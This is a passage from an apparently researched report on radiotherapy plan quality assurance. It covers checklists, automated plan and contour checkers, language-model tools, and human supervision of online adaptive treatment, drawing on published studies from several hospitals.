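The improvement was statistically significant for the physicists (p = 0.02) but not for the trainees (p = 0.08). Both comparisons have weaknesses. The physicists always used the checklist second, when they knew the system better. The trainees were randomly assigned to groups, but some in the checklist group dropped out. If the least diligent left, those who remained would have done better even without a checklist. The checklist probably still helps, because the two experiments had different flaws and gave similar results.

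The checklist helped most with errors that physicists had forgotten to look for. When the software had scaled the whole dose too high or too low, they found 25% of the errors without the checklist and 75% with it. They already did well at finding isocentre errors, which the system's report displayed clearly.

The main complaint, shared by most of the physicists, was that the 90-item first version was too long because it repeated much of their normal review. The researchers cut it to 18 items on the automated system's own weaknesses. The trainees who used the short version improved by about as much as the physicists had with the long one, so most of the 90 items were probably unnecessary. Participants reported no change in how long a review took.

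The planted errors did not include a wrong margin, so the study does not show whether a checklist would help with one. A "check the PTV margin" item would have prompted physicists A and B to look, but they might then have raised as many false alarms as their colleagues, because a reminder does not make the margin easier to measure. A better item would show the margin from the service request beside the one in the directive. Physicists would then compare two numbers, which they do well, instead of measuring the margin. This would not detect a fault in how the software expanded the contour, so someone would still need to test that separately.

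Training works only if people attend it and remember it. In the checklist study, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees said they had gone through all the videos and documents provided. Court's group ranked training near the bottom of its list and warnings in the user guide last, partly because many users never read the guide. The group did suggest telling users that different planning systems draw the same margin slightly differently, which might reduce the false alarms.

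Practice with planted errors may be more useful than a video. AAPM (2024) notes that a physicist can check several plans in a row without meeting a serious problem. Routine work therefore offers few chances to learn what a dangerous plan looks like. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* provides mock charts with errors based on the task group's list of high-risk failures. Departments that use such exercises should include plenty of correct plans and count false alarms, because a score based only on errors found would give full marks to physicist E, who found every wrong margin but also flagged 14 of the 16 correct ones.

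## Using software to check plans

The physicists tested by Court and colleagues compared doses well but measured margins poorly. A program can do both the same way for every patient if someone has written a rule for the check and the program can read the intended value. Physicists at several hospitals have written their own checking programs, partly because commercial ones can be expensive and hard to adapt. According to Semeniuk and Wroe, though, most departments still check plans mainly by hand.

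### How an automated check runs

Covington, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*, describe a tool built at the University of Michigan. It works like this:

1. A dosimetrist or physicist starts the tool inside the planning system.
2. The tool copies the plan and prescription from the hospital's databases and applies its rules, which takes about a minute.
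3. Each rule returns a pass, a flag or a report. A flag means that something needs a closer look. A report displays a value without judging it.
4. The physicist deals with the flags and reports, does the remaining checks by hand and saves the results in the patient's record.

For the man with prostate cancer, the plan would pass the dose rule if both it and the prescription specified 3 Gy a day. The tool would flag a beam energy that differed from the prescribed one. It might also report that the plan has no bolus, a layer of tissue-like material that raises the dose near the skin. He doesn't need one, but for a patient with a skin tumour the same report could reveal a serious omission.

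The team chose "flag" over "fail" because some flags are harmless. For example, a patient treated twice a day will trigger one because the daily dose limit differs from the limit for each session.

### Which checks a rule can settle

The first version of the Michigan tool automated 19 of the 33 items on the department's checklist. How much software can do depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of check | Example for the man with prostate cancer | What software can establish |
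|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Do the plan and prescription give the same dose? Are the shift instructions missing? | Whether two values match or an entry exists |
| Statistical comparison | Is the rectum's volume or dose unusual? | How far the plan differs from earlier ones |
| Clinical judgement | Should the target include the seminal vesicles? | Little, but it can display the relevant facts |

*Independent verification system for intracavitary brachytherapy* describes a system for checking plans for treatment with a radioactive source inside the body. It compares each plan with a reference plan and a statistical model. This kind of check should detect a source in an unusual position, although that position may be correct for the patient. It would probably miss a standard plan given to someone who needed a different one.

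In *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (2019), Liu, Bush and colleagues at Stanford listed 101 items for a physics check and judged 42 suitable for full or partial automation. They left review of the target contour to doctors, although they rated the severity of an error there at 8.4 out of 10.

Some checks that rely on human judgement can be turned into rules. Software might have caught the wrong CT scan in Gopan's mock charts by comparing the scan's date with the date of the planning appointment. It could also compare a 3 mm margin with the 4 and 6 mm in the planning directive, but only if the directive stores those numbers in a form it can read.

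### Did errors fall?

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that compared their own errors before and after introducing a tool. At Michigan, physicists recorded the errors they found on 37 days before the tool's release in February 2015 and on 44 days in the six months afterwards. Bolus errors fell by more than 70%. Errors in the reference dose, which the system uses to track how much radiation a patient has received, fell by 67%.

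The total fell only slightly, from about five errors a day to about four. Prescription errors remained common because dosimetrists ran the tool before anyone had entered the electronic prescription. Covington and colleagues also think the tool made errors easier to see, so physicists caught more of them.

Delays at the treatment machine are stronger evidence. They fell from 121 in the six months before the tool's release to 48 in the six months after. Delays from causes that the tool covers, such as a mismatched prescription or a booking on the wrong machine, fell from about 63 to 4, while other delays fell from about 58 to 44. The tool probably caused much of the drop, although radiographers also started using a new checklist two months after its release.

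Stanford's tool grew from 24 checks to 89 in nine months, and reported planning errors fell from 16.1 to 4.1 per 100 plans. These were voluntary reports, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a small comparison in which two physicists checked 20 plans, half of them with the tool:

| | Checked by hand | Checked with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 10 | 10 |
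| Errors found at the physics check | 5 | 1 |
| Average checking time | 21.7 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The lower number of errors in the second column is a good result because the planners had already used the tool to correct their plans. The comparison therefore measures error prevention and gives little evidence about whether physicists detect more errors with software. The planners working without the tool had also had nine months to get used to it, which may have made their unaided work worse. Even if the six errors were in six different plans, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the tool's favour about 7% of the time.

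At the Cleveland Clinic, the script that writes the plan report also runs the automatic check, and a physicist returns any plan whose report lacks the results, so the check is hard to skip. In *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* (2020), Xia, LaHurd and colleagues counted errors that radiographers reported after the physics review. The rate fell from 3.4% of plans in 2013 and 2014 to 1.5% in the next four years, and the rate of serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. But errors had begun to fall before the clinic adopted the tool, and it was also introducing standard documents and using checklists, so the tool's own effect is uncertain.

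### What people still find

In *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* (2025), Clouser, Chen and colleagues analysed a larger and more recent set of 7,882 physics checks, made at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between October 2020 and December 2024. Their program selects the tests that apply to each plan, about 54 on average, and divides the work between software and physicists.

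| Severity of error | Found by software | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,476 | 3,640 |
| Major | 242 | 437 |
| Plan rejected | 0 | 71 |

The software rejected no plans because, by design, only a physicist can reject one. It became better at finding major errors as the team automated more tests. In the last quarter of 2020, it found one and physicists found 38. In all of 2024, it found 62 and physicists found 54.

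Over the same period, the errors found by physicists fell from 0.84 to 0.29 per plan, while those found by software stayed at about 0.4. Clouser and colleagues point out that they had automated some manual tests and given planners new scripts that prevent errors earlier. The number found by physicists would also fall if they had started checking less carefully. Planting errors in some plans would help show which explanation is right.

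The number of errors found also depends on what the rules check. In October 2024, Semeniuk and Wroe added a rule to their tool in Rhode Island that compares the scheduled imaging with the prescribed imaging. The share of plans with an error rose from about 25% to about 55%. Staff had probably been making these mistakes all along without the tool detecting them. Most errors the tool found were minor, so a high count does not necessarily mean that patients were in danger.

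### Replacing copying with scripts

Scripts can also prevent errors by removing steps where people make them. For total body irradiation, which prepares some patients for a stem cell transplant, staff at the University of Colorado used to copy the prescription into a spreadsheet and then type the results into the planning system. In one case, someone entered 531 monitor units instead of 231, and a physicist caught the mistake.

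Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of automation into an existing clinical workflow to improve efficiency*, describe a script that passes the numbers between the two programs and builds the plan. In three timed cases with each method, planning time fell from an average of 45 minutes to less than 20. The team also recalculated the plans of 25 former patients to confirm that the script gave the same results.

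Staff reported no planning incidents for this treatment in the next six months. They had previously reported about one every three months, so a six-month gap would occur by chance about one time in seven. Thomas and colleagues say it is too early to claim a reduction in risk. Someone still has to enter the prescription and the patient's thickness, and the script copies those values even if they are wrong.

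A similar problem arose at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which used a script to calculate and print the instructions for shifting patients from their reference marks. *Use of automation to eliminate shift errors* (Covington, Popple and Cardan, 2020) found eight shift errors among 68 reported events, none caused by faulty arithmetic. In seven cases a dosimetrist had put the plan's starting point in the wrong place, and in the eighth a dosimetrist had accidentally overwritten the calculated shift.

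The researchers then wrote a second script that works out the starting point from the markers on the patient's skin. It flagged all six of the faulty plans they could test, with errors from 2.7 to 82.3 mm. This check is useful because it does not rely on the starting point the planner chose, but it works only if someone has outlined the right markers and named them correctly.

### Checking contours automatically

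Contours are harder to check, because there is usually no correct version to compare them with. The review *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* divides checking methods into those that assess a single set of contours and those that compare it with another set. Rhee and colleagues used a second contouring program to make this kind of comparison.

Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a checker that can review contours drawn by either people or software (*Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*). They trained it on scans with contours that clinicians had approved. The checker scrambles the contour under review, rebuilds it from the scan and highlights where the two versions differ.

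The team altered contours in 278 test cases. The checker's differences increased in the right place when the team removed one or two slices from the top of the brainstem, but not when it added one or two there. Many of the training contours predated clear guidelines and varied a lot, so an extra slice may have made a contour look more typical. Because the results are averages over many patients, they do not show how many individual errors the checker would flag for a reviewer, or how many false alarms it would raise.

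In *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) detected 94 to 98% of poor contours, depending on the organ, but their test set contained only 12 patients and the automatic contours came from one product. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction* uses a predicted dose to focus the review of organs in the brain, which could help reviewers decide, before a plan exists, which errors matter.

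Some contouring models estimate their own uncertainty. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) describes one that draws nine structures in the chest. Given one poor contour and one good one, a classifier using the model's uncertainty would rank the poor one as riskier 96% of the time. The paper proposes accepting confident contours of easy structures automatically and sending targets and the oesophagus to a person.

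That figure pools all nine structures, and results for individual structures were lower. The confidence estimate also comes from the same model that drew the contour and, as with the uncertainty maps discussed earlier, may be high even when the contour is wrong. High confidence is therefore a weak reason to skip a review.

### When a missing contour counts as a pass

In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined two experimental checkers meant to pass low-risk contours and send the rest to a person. Of 3,968 contours in the Mayo Clinic's archive, 1,167 were blank although the organ was present. Both checkers passed every one of these, although a blank contour should be the easiest error to catch. Blank contours made up about 76% of the contours each checker passed.

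The cause was how the researchers had defined an error. For example, a contour counted as wrong if its dose differed from the dose in the clinician's version by more than 20%. A blank contour has no dose, so the program could not calculate a difference, and the missing result counted as no error.

Passing blank contours made the checkers look far more useful than they were. One appeared to spare people from reviewing 38% of the contours, but this fell to 9% when people reviewed all the blank ones. Blank contours are probably much rarer in commercial products, because the archive included output from early in a network's training. But if a department trusted a checker that had passed a blank contour, the optimiser could receive a plan with no dose limit for that organ.

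Moon and colleagues repeated the test with planted errors in contours from 100 other patients. A new checker distinguished fairly well between good and bad contours but still passed all 544 blank ones. In a separate set of patients, making the checker stricter did not solve the problem, because it gave blank contours such low risk scores that rejecting them would have meant rejecting every contour. Requiring the program to send a contour to a person whenever it could not measure something removed all 544 blank contours from the passes without changing any of the other 1,034.

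No automated plan check should show a green tick if the prescription is missing or the program cannot open a file.

### Language models as plan checkers

Doctors' notes are hard to interpret with fixed rules, so researchers are trying language models. Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, used one to identify the treatment site from 52 patients' notes and compared its answers with those of a physicist and a physician. They wanted to clarify incomplete scan orders, but a plan check could use the same method to compare the notes with the plan. At Stanford, treating the wrong site had the highest severity score on the list, 9.3 out of 10.

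Language models can also help evaluate finished plans. *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant information before it answers. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review, describes a design in which ordinary code checks the doses and limits, and a language model writes the explanation. This division seems sensible because the reviewer can compare the explanation with the calculated values.

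A model also needs a way to act on the problems it finds. Nusrat and Thind examined 39 runs of SAGE, a planning agent based on a language model. In four of them, one dose goal failed at every attempt. The agent identified the failure in every reply but had no command for stopping and asking for help. In the team's main test, four planning systems submitted a plan for every case that could be planned, but 24% of those plans missed an essential goal that an existing plan had met. Because the goals were written down, a separate check using a fixed rule could have stopped those plans.

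### Errors that the planner and checker share

The main argument for automated checks is that software does not tire, so it applies the thirtieth rule as reliably as the first. But if it misses an error in a plan, running the same check again will miss it too.

The planning software and the checker can also share a mistake. Suppose that a user enters a 3 mm margin for the man with prostate cancer, and the checker takes the intended margin from that entry. The two values agree, and the check adds false reassurance. To be independent, a checker needs:

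- **Its own source for the intended value.** It should compare the plan with the oncologist's signed directive, not with a form that the planner filled in.
- **Its own method.** Alabama's second script works out the starting point from the skin markers, for example, and does not reuse the planner's choice.
- **Tests by people who did not write it.** At the Mayo Clinic, a separate group of users tries out the program before release.

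Using a separate company's product does not guarantee an independent check if it reads the same wrong entry, and separation also has drawbacks. The Michigan team kept its tool inside the planning system so that nobody would have to verify a data transfer. The Rhode Island tool reads a copy of the record-and-verify database, which protects the original but leaves out the positions of the leaves that shape the beam, so a person still has to check those to prevent a repeat of the New York overdose.

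People may also stop checking what they think the software covers. At Michigan, two of the delays involving bolus occurred because staff did not act on the bolus status in the tool's report. The department had also dropped a second plan check and shortened the first weekly check, which accounted for about 288 of the 489 hours the team estimated it saved in a year. This made the remaining check more important, but staff did not have to rerun the tool after minor changes to a plan.

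Planners may rely on the tool too. At Stanford, 13.3% of the individual checks failed on planners' first run of the tool and 4.5% on their last, so they were correcting many of their errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some planners may have let the tool find mistakes they would once have looked for themselves. Semeniuk and Wroe advise against giving trainees access from the first day, in case they never learn to check a plan without it.

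### Who maintains the rules

Rules go out of date when a department changes its equipment or procedures. In 2017 the Cleveland Clinic replaced five of its six treatment machines, and reported errors rose from 18 to 46. Most were interruptions or minor problems. The team wrote new rules during the year, and errors fell to 33 in 2018. It also added rules after new kinds of error, and the list grew from 15 items to 27.

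A change in procedure can also cause false alarms. At the Mayo Clinic, staff changed how they linked several plans to one prescription, and the program reported false mismatches until someone corrected the rule. Clouser and colleagues look for cases where the software and the physicist gave different answers. A sudden increase in such cases may mean that staff changed a procedure without updating the rule.

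Software updates are another risk. Thomas and colleagues had to revise some of their other scripts after a major update to the planning system. Departments should therefore retest their checks after each update, using plans with known errors. The Michigan team built more than 100 such plans, with an average of 11 errors each, then compared the tool's results with manual checks of more than 100 real plans.

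In these hospitals, physicists did much of the maintenance, sometimes with software engineers. Stanford's team reviewed reported errors every two months. The hospital still uses the tool and updates it routinely, according to *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for total marrow lymphoid irradiation*. The Mayo Clinic keeps a plain-language description of each rule and its known limitations, so physicists who cannot program can see what it covers, but only colleagues who can program can review the code. A department that depends on one physicist for this should train a second before the first leaves.

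## Supervising treatment adapted while the patient is on the table

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff repeat the contouring, planning and checking at every fraction, often in about half an hour. The patient lies on the treatment table throughout, so staff can't test the new plan on the machine before using it.

### One session, step by step

Some adaptive machines take a cone-beam CT, in which an X-ray source and detector rotate around the patient. Others contain an MRI scanner, which shows soft tissue more clearly but usually makes sessions longer.

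Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, analysed 613 sessions for 34 men with prostate cancer at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The hospital used Ethos, a cone-beam CT system made by Varian. For the man with prostate cancer, a session there might go like this:

1. Radiographers position him and take the first scan.
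2. Software outlines his bladder, rectum, prostate, seminal vesicles and bowel. A radiographer reviews and corrects the outlines (3 minutes).
3. The software produces the targets, and an oncologist reviews them (3 minutes).
4. The software recalculates the original plan on the day's anatomy and also designs a new, adapted plan. Staff choose between them (6 minutes).
5. A separate program recalculates the dose, and an oncologist and a physicist approve the plan.
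6. Staff take a second scan to see whether anything has moved, then treat him. This step and the dose check take 6 minutes together.

These times are medians. The median for the whole visit, including positioning, was 24 minutes. People have to make a decision at four points:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the organs right? | Radiographer | Outlines on the day's scan | A wrong line where the scan has little contrast |
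| Are the targets right? | Oncologist | Targets on the same scan | Microscopic disease, which no scan shows |
| Is the plan acceptable? | Oncologist and physicist | Doses in both plans and the result of the second calculation | A contour error, because the doses are measured on the day's contours |
| Is he still in the right position? | Staff at the machine | The second scan | Movement after that scan |

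All the adapted plans in Berlin passed the second dose calculation. This is good evidence that the arithmetic was right, but the check cannot show whether the prostate was in the right place.

Both calculations may also share an error in tissue density. Older versions of Ethos estimate density by warping the planning CT to fit the day's anatomy, and the estimate can be wrong when a gas bubble appears or disappears. In their Würzburg risk analysis, Wegener and colleagues ranked such changes among the 20 highest risks and recommended calculating the dose directly on the day's scan.

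How the software produces the targets affects who checks them. Kalinauskaite and colleagues first had it stretch the targets from the planning scan to fit two or three of the day's organs. They later had it build the targets directly from the prostate and seminal vesicles. Oncologists corrected the targets in 11% of sessions with the later method, compared with 61% when the software fitted them to two organs and 51% when it used three.

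But much of the work had moved to the radiographers, who corrected the prostate outline in 82% of the sessions that used one. Their review took 4.3 minutes, compared with 2.2 under the two-organ method, while the oncologist's took 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.6. The total length of the visit did not change significantly.

Sessions take longer for other cancers. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 33 minutes over 744 sessions in Amsterdam. Reviewing the contours took 10 minutes of that, and delivering the beam took less than 3.

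### What is harder than in ordinary planning

In an adaptive session, the bladder keeps filling while staff deliberate, so a careful correction can be out of date by the time the beam is on. In Berlin, each extra minute between the two scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the target area by about 1.1. A major contour correction added an estimated 5.6 minutes, which at that rate would raise the odds by about 70%.

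The second scan is meant to catch this. In Amsterdam, it showed part of the uterus outside the PTV in 60 sessions (8.1%). Staff could shift the patient, ask her to empty her bladder or release gas from the rectum, and in five sessions they started again. These measures often failed. In 27 of the 57 sessions where staff took corrective action, part of the uterus was outside the PTV on a third scan after treatment. Barten and colleagues did not think the margins needed to change, because the part outside was usually a small area at the top of the uterus, far from the tumour, and the patients later received further radiation from inside the body.

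The lack of a test on the machine matters most for errors in delivery, such as the missing leaf instructions in the New York accident. Staff can partly make up for it by measuring the radiation that leaves the patient during treatment. *First implementation of full-workflow automation in radiotherapy* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports such measurements for ten patients with rectal cancer in Shanghai, whose first plan was made entirely on the treatment table in about 23 minutes. The measurements matched the calculated dose well, but they come after each beam, so staff would find an error only once that beam had been delivered, when they could still stop the next one.

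Repetition is also a problem. Treating a man with 20 adaptive fractions requires 80 decisions of the kind in the table, most of them routine. In Würzburg, staff left out the scan just before treatment three times in the first year.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

An uncorrected contour error does much less harm if its location changes from day to day. Suppose a man is having 60 Gy to the prostate in 20 fractions, with a 5 mm margin around the contour to form the planning target volume (PTV). Each day's contour misses the outer 7 mm of the prostate at one of four places, so the outer 2 mm there is outside the PTV. If the dose falls by 10% per millimetre beyond the PTV, that edge of the prostate receives 2.4 Gy that day instead of 3 Gy.

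| | Same place every day | Each place on five days |
|---|---|---|
| Dose at the worst place | 20 × 2.4 = 48 Gy | (15 × 3) + (5 × 2.4) = 57 Gy |
| Shortfall | 20% | 5% |

The daily error is the same size in both cases. When its location varies, four places are each slightly underdosed, but when it recurs in the same place, that place receives a fifth less than its planned dose and tumour cells there are more likely to survive.

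A widely used formula for safety margins, developed by Marcel van Herk and colleagues, reflects this difference. It multiplies the typical size (standard deviation) of systematic errors by 2.5 and that of random errors by 0.7, so a systematic error of 2 mm needs a margin of 5 mm, while a random error of the same size needs only 1.4 mm.

Errors have less chance to even out over a short course. If each of five fractions misses one of four places, at least one place is missed two or more times, so the shortfall at the worst place is at least 8%.

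Errors can repeat from session to session for several reasons. The software may misread the same low-contrast edge each time. A mistake in the original target can carry over, as can a wrong margin or dose goal in the template. Guberina and colleagues found that daily review removes only part of a contour error.

People can also introduce repeated errors. In Berlin, the increase in prostate volume from the planning scan was 3 to 6 percentage points larger in sessions where staff made corrections than in sessions without corrections. Kalinauskaite and colleagues could not tell whether the prostates had swollen or the staff had drawn them too large.

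### Falling back on the original plan

Staff nearly always choose the adapted plan. They did so in 95% of the Berlin sessions and in all but one of the 744 in Amsterdam, where they rejected one adapted plan because it spread too much dose outside the target. The criteria in *Online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer using a simultaneous integrated boost* are typical. Staff compare how well each plan meets its dose goals, how closely the dose fits the target and whether any tissue outside it receives more than 107% of the prescription.

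Comparing the original and adapted plans on the day's contours favours the adapted plan if those contours are wrong. For example, if the software draws the back of the prostate 5 mm too far forward and labels the missing strip as rectum, the adapted plan spares the strip and appears to protect the rectum well. The original plan still correctly treats the strip, but appears to overdose the rectum. A reviewer who looks only at the dose figures would reject the original plan, even though it is the better one.

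The original plan is also an imperfect fallback. If a department uses smaller margins for adaptive treatment, the original plan may miss the target once the anatomy has changed. Wegener and colleagues warn of this risk in the rare cases when the machine fails to produce an adapted plan. In Amsterdam, the original plans would have underdosed the target in several patients.

Departments need to decide in advance when the original plan is acceptable and when to restart or send the patient home. *Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* describes an early MRI-guided programme in which staff checked the dose the original plan would give that day before deciding whether to adapt it. This makes the original plan the default, which is reasonable only if its margins allow for ordinary daily changes.

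### What has gone wrong in adaptive programmes

Wegener and colleagues recorded 66 irregularities related to adaptive treatment in their first 400 fractions, about one for every six. Most were good catches made during routine checks.

| Type of irregularity | Number |
|---|---|
| Contouring | 29 |
| Changes in the patient's anatomy | 16 |
| Human or workflow errors | 8 |
| Treatment planning | 6 |
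| Limits of the machine, such as poor images | 5 |
| Machine faults | 2 |

In 24 of the contouring cases, the software's target was worse than the original target moved into position with its shape unchanged. The team had set the software to adapt the PTV directly, but now prefers to adapt the CTV and have the software add the margin again each day.

The highest risk in the team's updated analysis was that an oncologist who did not know the patient would have to take over a session. Even an oncologist fully trained on the machine may not know why a colleague drew the target in an unusual way. Better notes would help, and ASTRO offers a model form with space for the target, the important organs, the reason for adapting and any unusual anatomy.

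*Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (Forghani, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 incidents from 2024, all involving Ethos. Two American institutions took part in the review. Staff error was the most common category of incident.

| Main cause | Incidents | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 23 | Patient's arm in the wrong position (5), patient more than 5 cm from the treatment position (4) |
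| Patient | 11 | Organ moved into the high-dose area (6) |
| System | 7 | First adapted plan exceeded an organ's dose limit (3) |

Forghani's team classed only one incident as poor automatic contouring, far fewer than in Würzburg. The difference is probably due largely to reporting rather than better software. Würzburg staff recorded any contour problems after every fraction, whereas few people would report a bad contour as an incident, because correcting one is a normal part of adaptive treatment. Forghani's team also classed three cases of organs outlined too small near the target as staff errors, although software may have drawn the first version.

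The published list does not separate the incidents that reached patients from the rest, but the team describes three in detail. All involved cancer of the pancreas, and the team recreated them for a treatment of 50 Gy in five fractions:

- Someone drew part of the target outside the contour ring, the zone around the target where staff check the organs closely. Nobody noticed until a scan halfway through the treatment. In the reconstruction, part of the liver received the full daily dose of 10 Gy.
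- The stomach moved into the high-dose area after staff had approved the plan. They saw this on the second scan, waited five minutes, scanned again and cancelled the session. If they had gone ahead, the small bowel would have received about 10 Gy against a limit of 6.6 Gy.
- A patient kept the left arm down when the plan required it up. A worksheet recorded the change of position, but staff overlooked it. The extra dose to the organs was tiny, at most 0.14 Gy per fraction in the measurements reported.

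The second scan prevented the most harm here because it showed a problem that arose after staff approved the plan. The contour error was already present at approval, but staff did not catch it. Forghani and colleagues suggest checking for dose far outside the contour ring and giving the optimiser a strict dose limit for everything beyond the ring. The dose limit seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on someone noticing the error.

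The best numbers for MRI-guided treatment machines come from a risk analysis of full replanning at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, where appointments last 60 to 90 minutes. Liang, Aliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow*, found 264 possible failures and ranked 82 as high priority, including 46 in contouring and 16 in planning.

Many of these were slips in using the software. Staff might edit the contours on the wrong scan, start from an outdated plan or forget to rebuild the margins after changing the target. They might also forget to press the button that updates the outline used to track movement during treatment, and so monitor the wrong area while the beam is on. The team scored each failure as if no checks were in place, so the scores show where checks are needed but are a poor guide to how often patients are harmed.

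### When radiographers lead the session

Radiographers, called radiation therapists in many countries, now lead adaptive sessions in several hospitals. In Amsterdam, they train on a simulator and complete ten supervised sessions before working independently. They follow a "traffic-light" protocol in which green means continue, orange means discuss the problem with an expert after treatment, and red means stop and call an oncologist or physicist.

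Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer*, studied 280 adaptive sessions in 14 patients. Experts attended each patient's first session. In the other 266, radiographers called for help 46 times (17%), most often because the machine output in the new plan differed from that in the original. Sessions averaged 24.1 minutes, compared with 27.6 when the whole team attended, but the team sessions took place earlier, when everyone had less experience.

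Oncologists later reviewed the radiographers' tumour contours from 84 sessions:

| Oncologist's verdict | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Similar to their own judgement | 51 |
| Would have changed it by less than 3 mm | 22 |
| Would have changed it by 3 to 6 mm | 11 |
| Unacceptable, with tumour outside the PTV | 0 |

These oncologists were judging existing contours, so anchoring may have inflated the agreement. Williams, Mohajer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring*, note a similar pattern in two prostate studies. The Dice overlap was above 0.99 when oncologists decided whether to amend radiographers' contours, compared with 0.92 in a study without this risk of anchoring.

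At the Royal Marsden in London, Williams and colleagues had radiographers and oncologists separately outline the bladder target for 95 fractions on an MRI machine, with each person's contours hidden from the others. The median overlap was 0.92, and both groups took a median of 6 minutes when working online. In 46 sessions, the patient's plan was based on a radiographer's contour. All 46 plans gave enough dose to at least 99% of the target as an oncologist had drawn it.

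This is the strongest comparison available, but the margins were 5 to 15 mm, wide enough to hide many differences. Both groups also started from the same automatic contour, so they may share its errors.

The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from Toronto. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* (Moreira, Rosewall and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 men treated when oncologists led the sessions with 88 treated after radiographers took over.

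| | Oncologist-led | Radiographer-led |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse urinary symptoms before treatment | 17% | 43% |
| Moderate or worse urinary side effects during treatment | 9% | 27% |
| Free of recurrence on blood tests at three years | 93.5% | 95.0% |

The difference in side effects disappeared after treatment, and the men's earlier symptoms probably explain much of it, but maybe not all. After the researchers adjusted for those symptoms and other factors, the association between side effects and who led the sessions was still close to statistically significant (p = 0.059), and all four severe side effects occurred in the radiographer-led group. The men were not randomly assigned, and the two groups received different mixes of treatment. The recurrence figures are reassuring but based on only 11 recurrences.

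Moreira and colleagues also found very similar doses in the two groups. They took these doses from the daily plans, which used the contours approved in each session, so the similarity is weak evidence that the contours were equally accurate.

Radiographer-led sessions are not always faster. In *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*, adaptation for prostate cancer took 25 minutes instead of 28 when radiographers led, but the time did not change significantly for the other three types of treatment.

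### Does an expert have to attend every session?

Those who want experts present argue that the important decisions still depend on clinical judgement. Lin, Kavanaugh and colleagues point out in *Physicists should perform reference planning for CBCT guided online adaptive radiotherapy* (2023) that many critical steps need expert attention even on highly automated systems. Yu and colleagues insist on an oncologist and a physicist throughout, because of the potential pitfalls of AI. Their results support some caution, because although they describe the changes to the automatic targets as minor, the 95th-percentile distance between the contours before and after correction averaged 18 mm.

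Remote support also has a built-in weakness, because radiographers call an expert only when they notice a problem or a number crosses a limit. When a contour is wrong but plausible, neither happens, so they don't call.

Shepherd, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Online adaptive radiotherapy*, argue for sessions led by radiographers, because few patients can have the treatment if every fraction has to wait for an oncologist. They want departments to certify radiographers for specific decisions, audit their contours and reassess them after a long absence or a software upgrade. This is easier in countries such as the UK, Canada and Australia than in those where the law reserves adaptive decisions for doctors or physicists.

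Having an expert in the room also doesn't guarantee adequate supervision. All the people who under-corrected contours in Guberina's experiment were physicians. The oncologist on duty may never have met the patient, whom the same radiographers may have treated all week. When Wegener's team rescored 20 risks for a hypothetical radiographer-only service, the overall risk hardly changed, and the risk from staff not knowing the patient fell the most. These scores were estimates by people who had never worked in such a service.

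The length of treatment should probably influence the choice. A check after the session can't correct that day's dose, but it can stop the error from repeating. In Amsterdam, after an initial period of closer checks, experienced radiographers review the cervical treatments once a week, so a repeated error could affect five of 25 fractions before anyone finds it. In a five-fraction treatment of the pancreas, a single bad session is also a fifth of the course, and the bowel may be millimetres from the target, so the case for having an expert present is much stronger.

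Some departments split supervision between oncologists and physicists. In the lung cancer programme described in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*, an oncologist leads the first of 15 sessions and at least one a week after that. Physicists lead the others with an oncologist on site, and the contours, plan and images are checked afterwards. The software copies the target without changing its shape, and only an oncologist may alter it. This limits what can go wrong in the oncologist's absence, but it suits only tumours that keep roughly the same shape.

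None of the studies comparing radiographers with oncologists included deliberate errors, so they show how similar the two groups' contours are but not which group is better at catching a bad one. Departments could test this fairly easily on the simulators they already use for training. Forghani's team has recreated real incidents in one of these simulators but has not yet measured whether practising on them helps staff find errors.

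## How much human review is needed, and what the rules require

Regulators and professional bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union expect a trained person to review what contouring software produces. None of the rules described here sets a minimum time for the review or the share of errors a reviewer should catch. Departments have to decide both themselves, often while short of staff.

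### The British rules

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, set the main condition for NHS use of AI contouring in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). It allowed hospitals to use nine products if a trained healthcare professional reviews every contour and edits it where needed.

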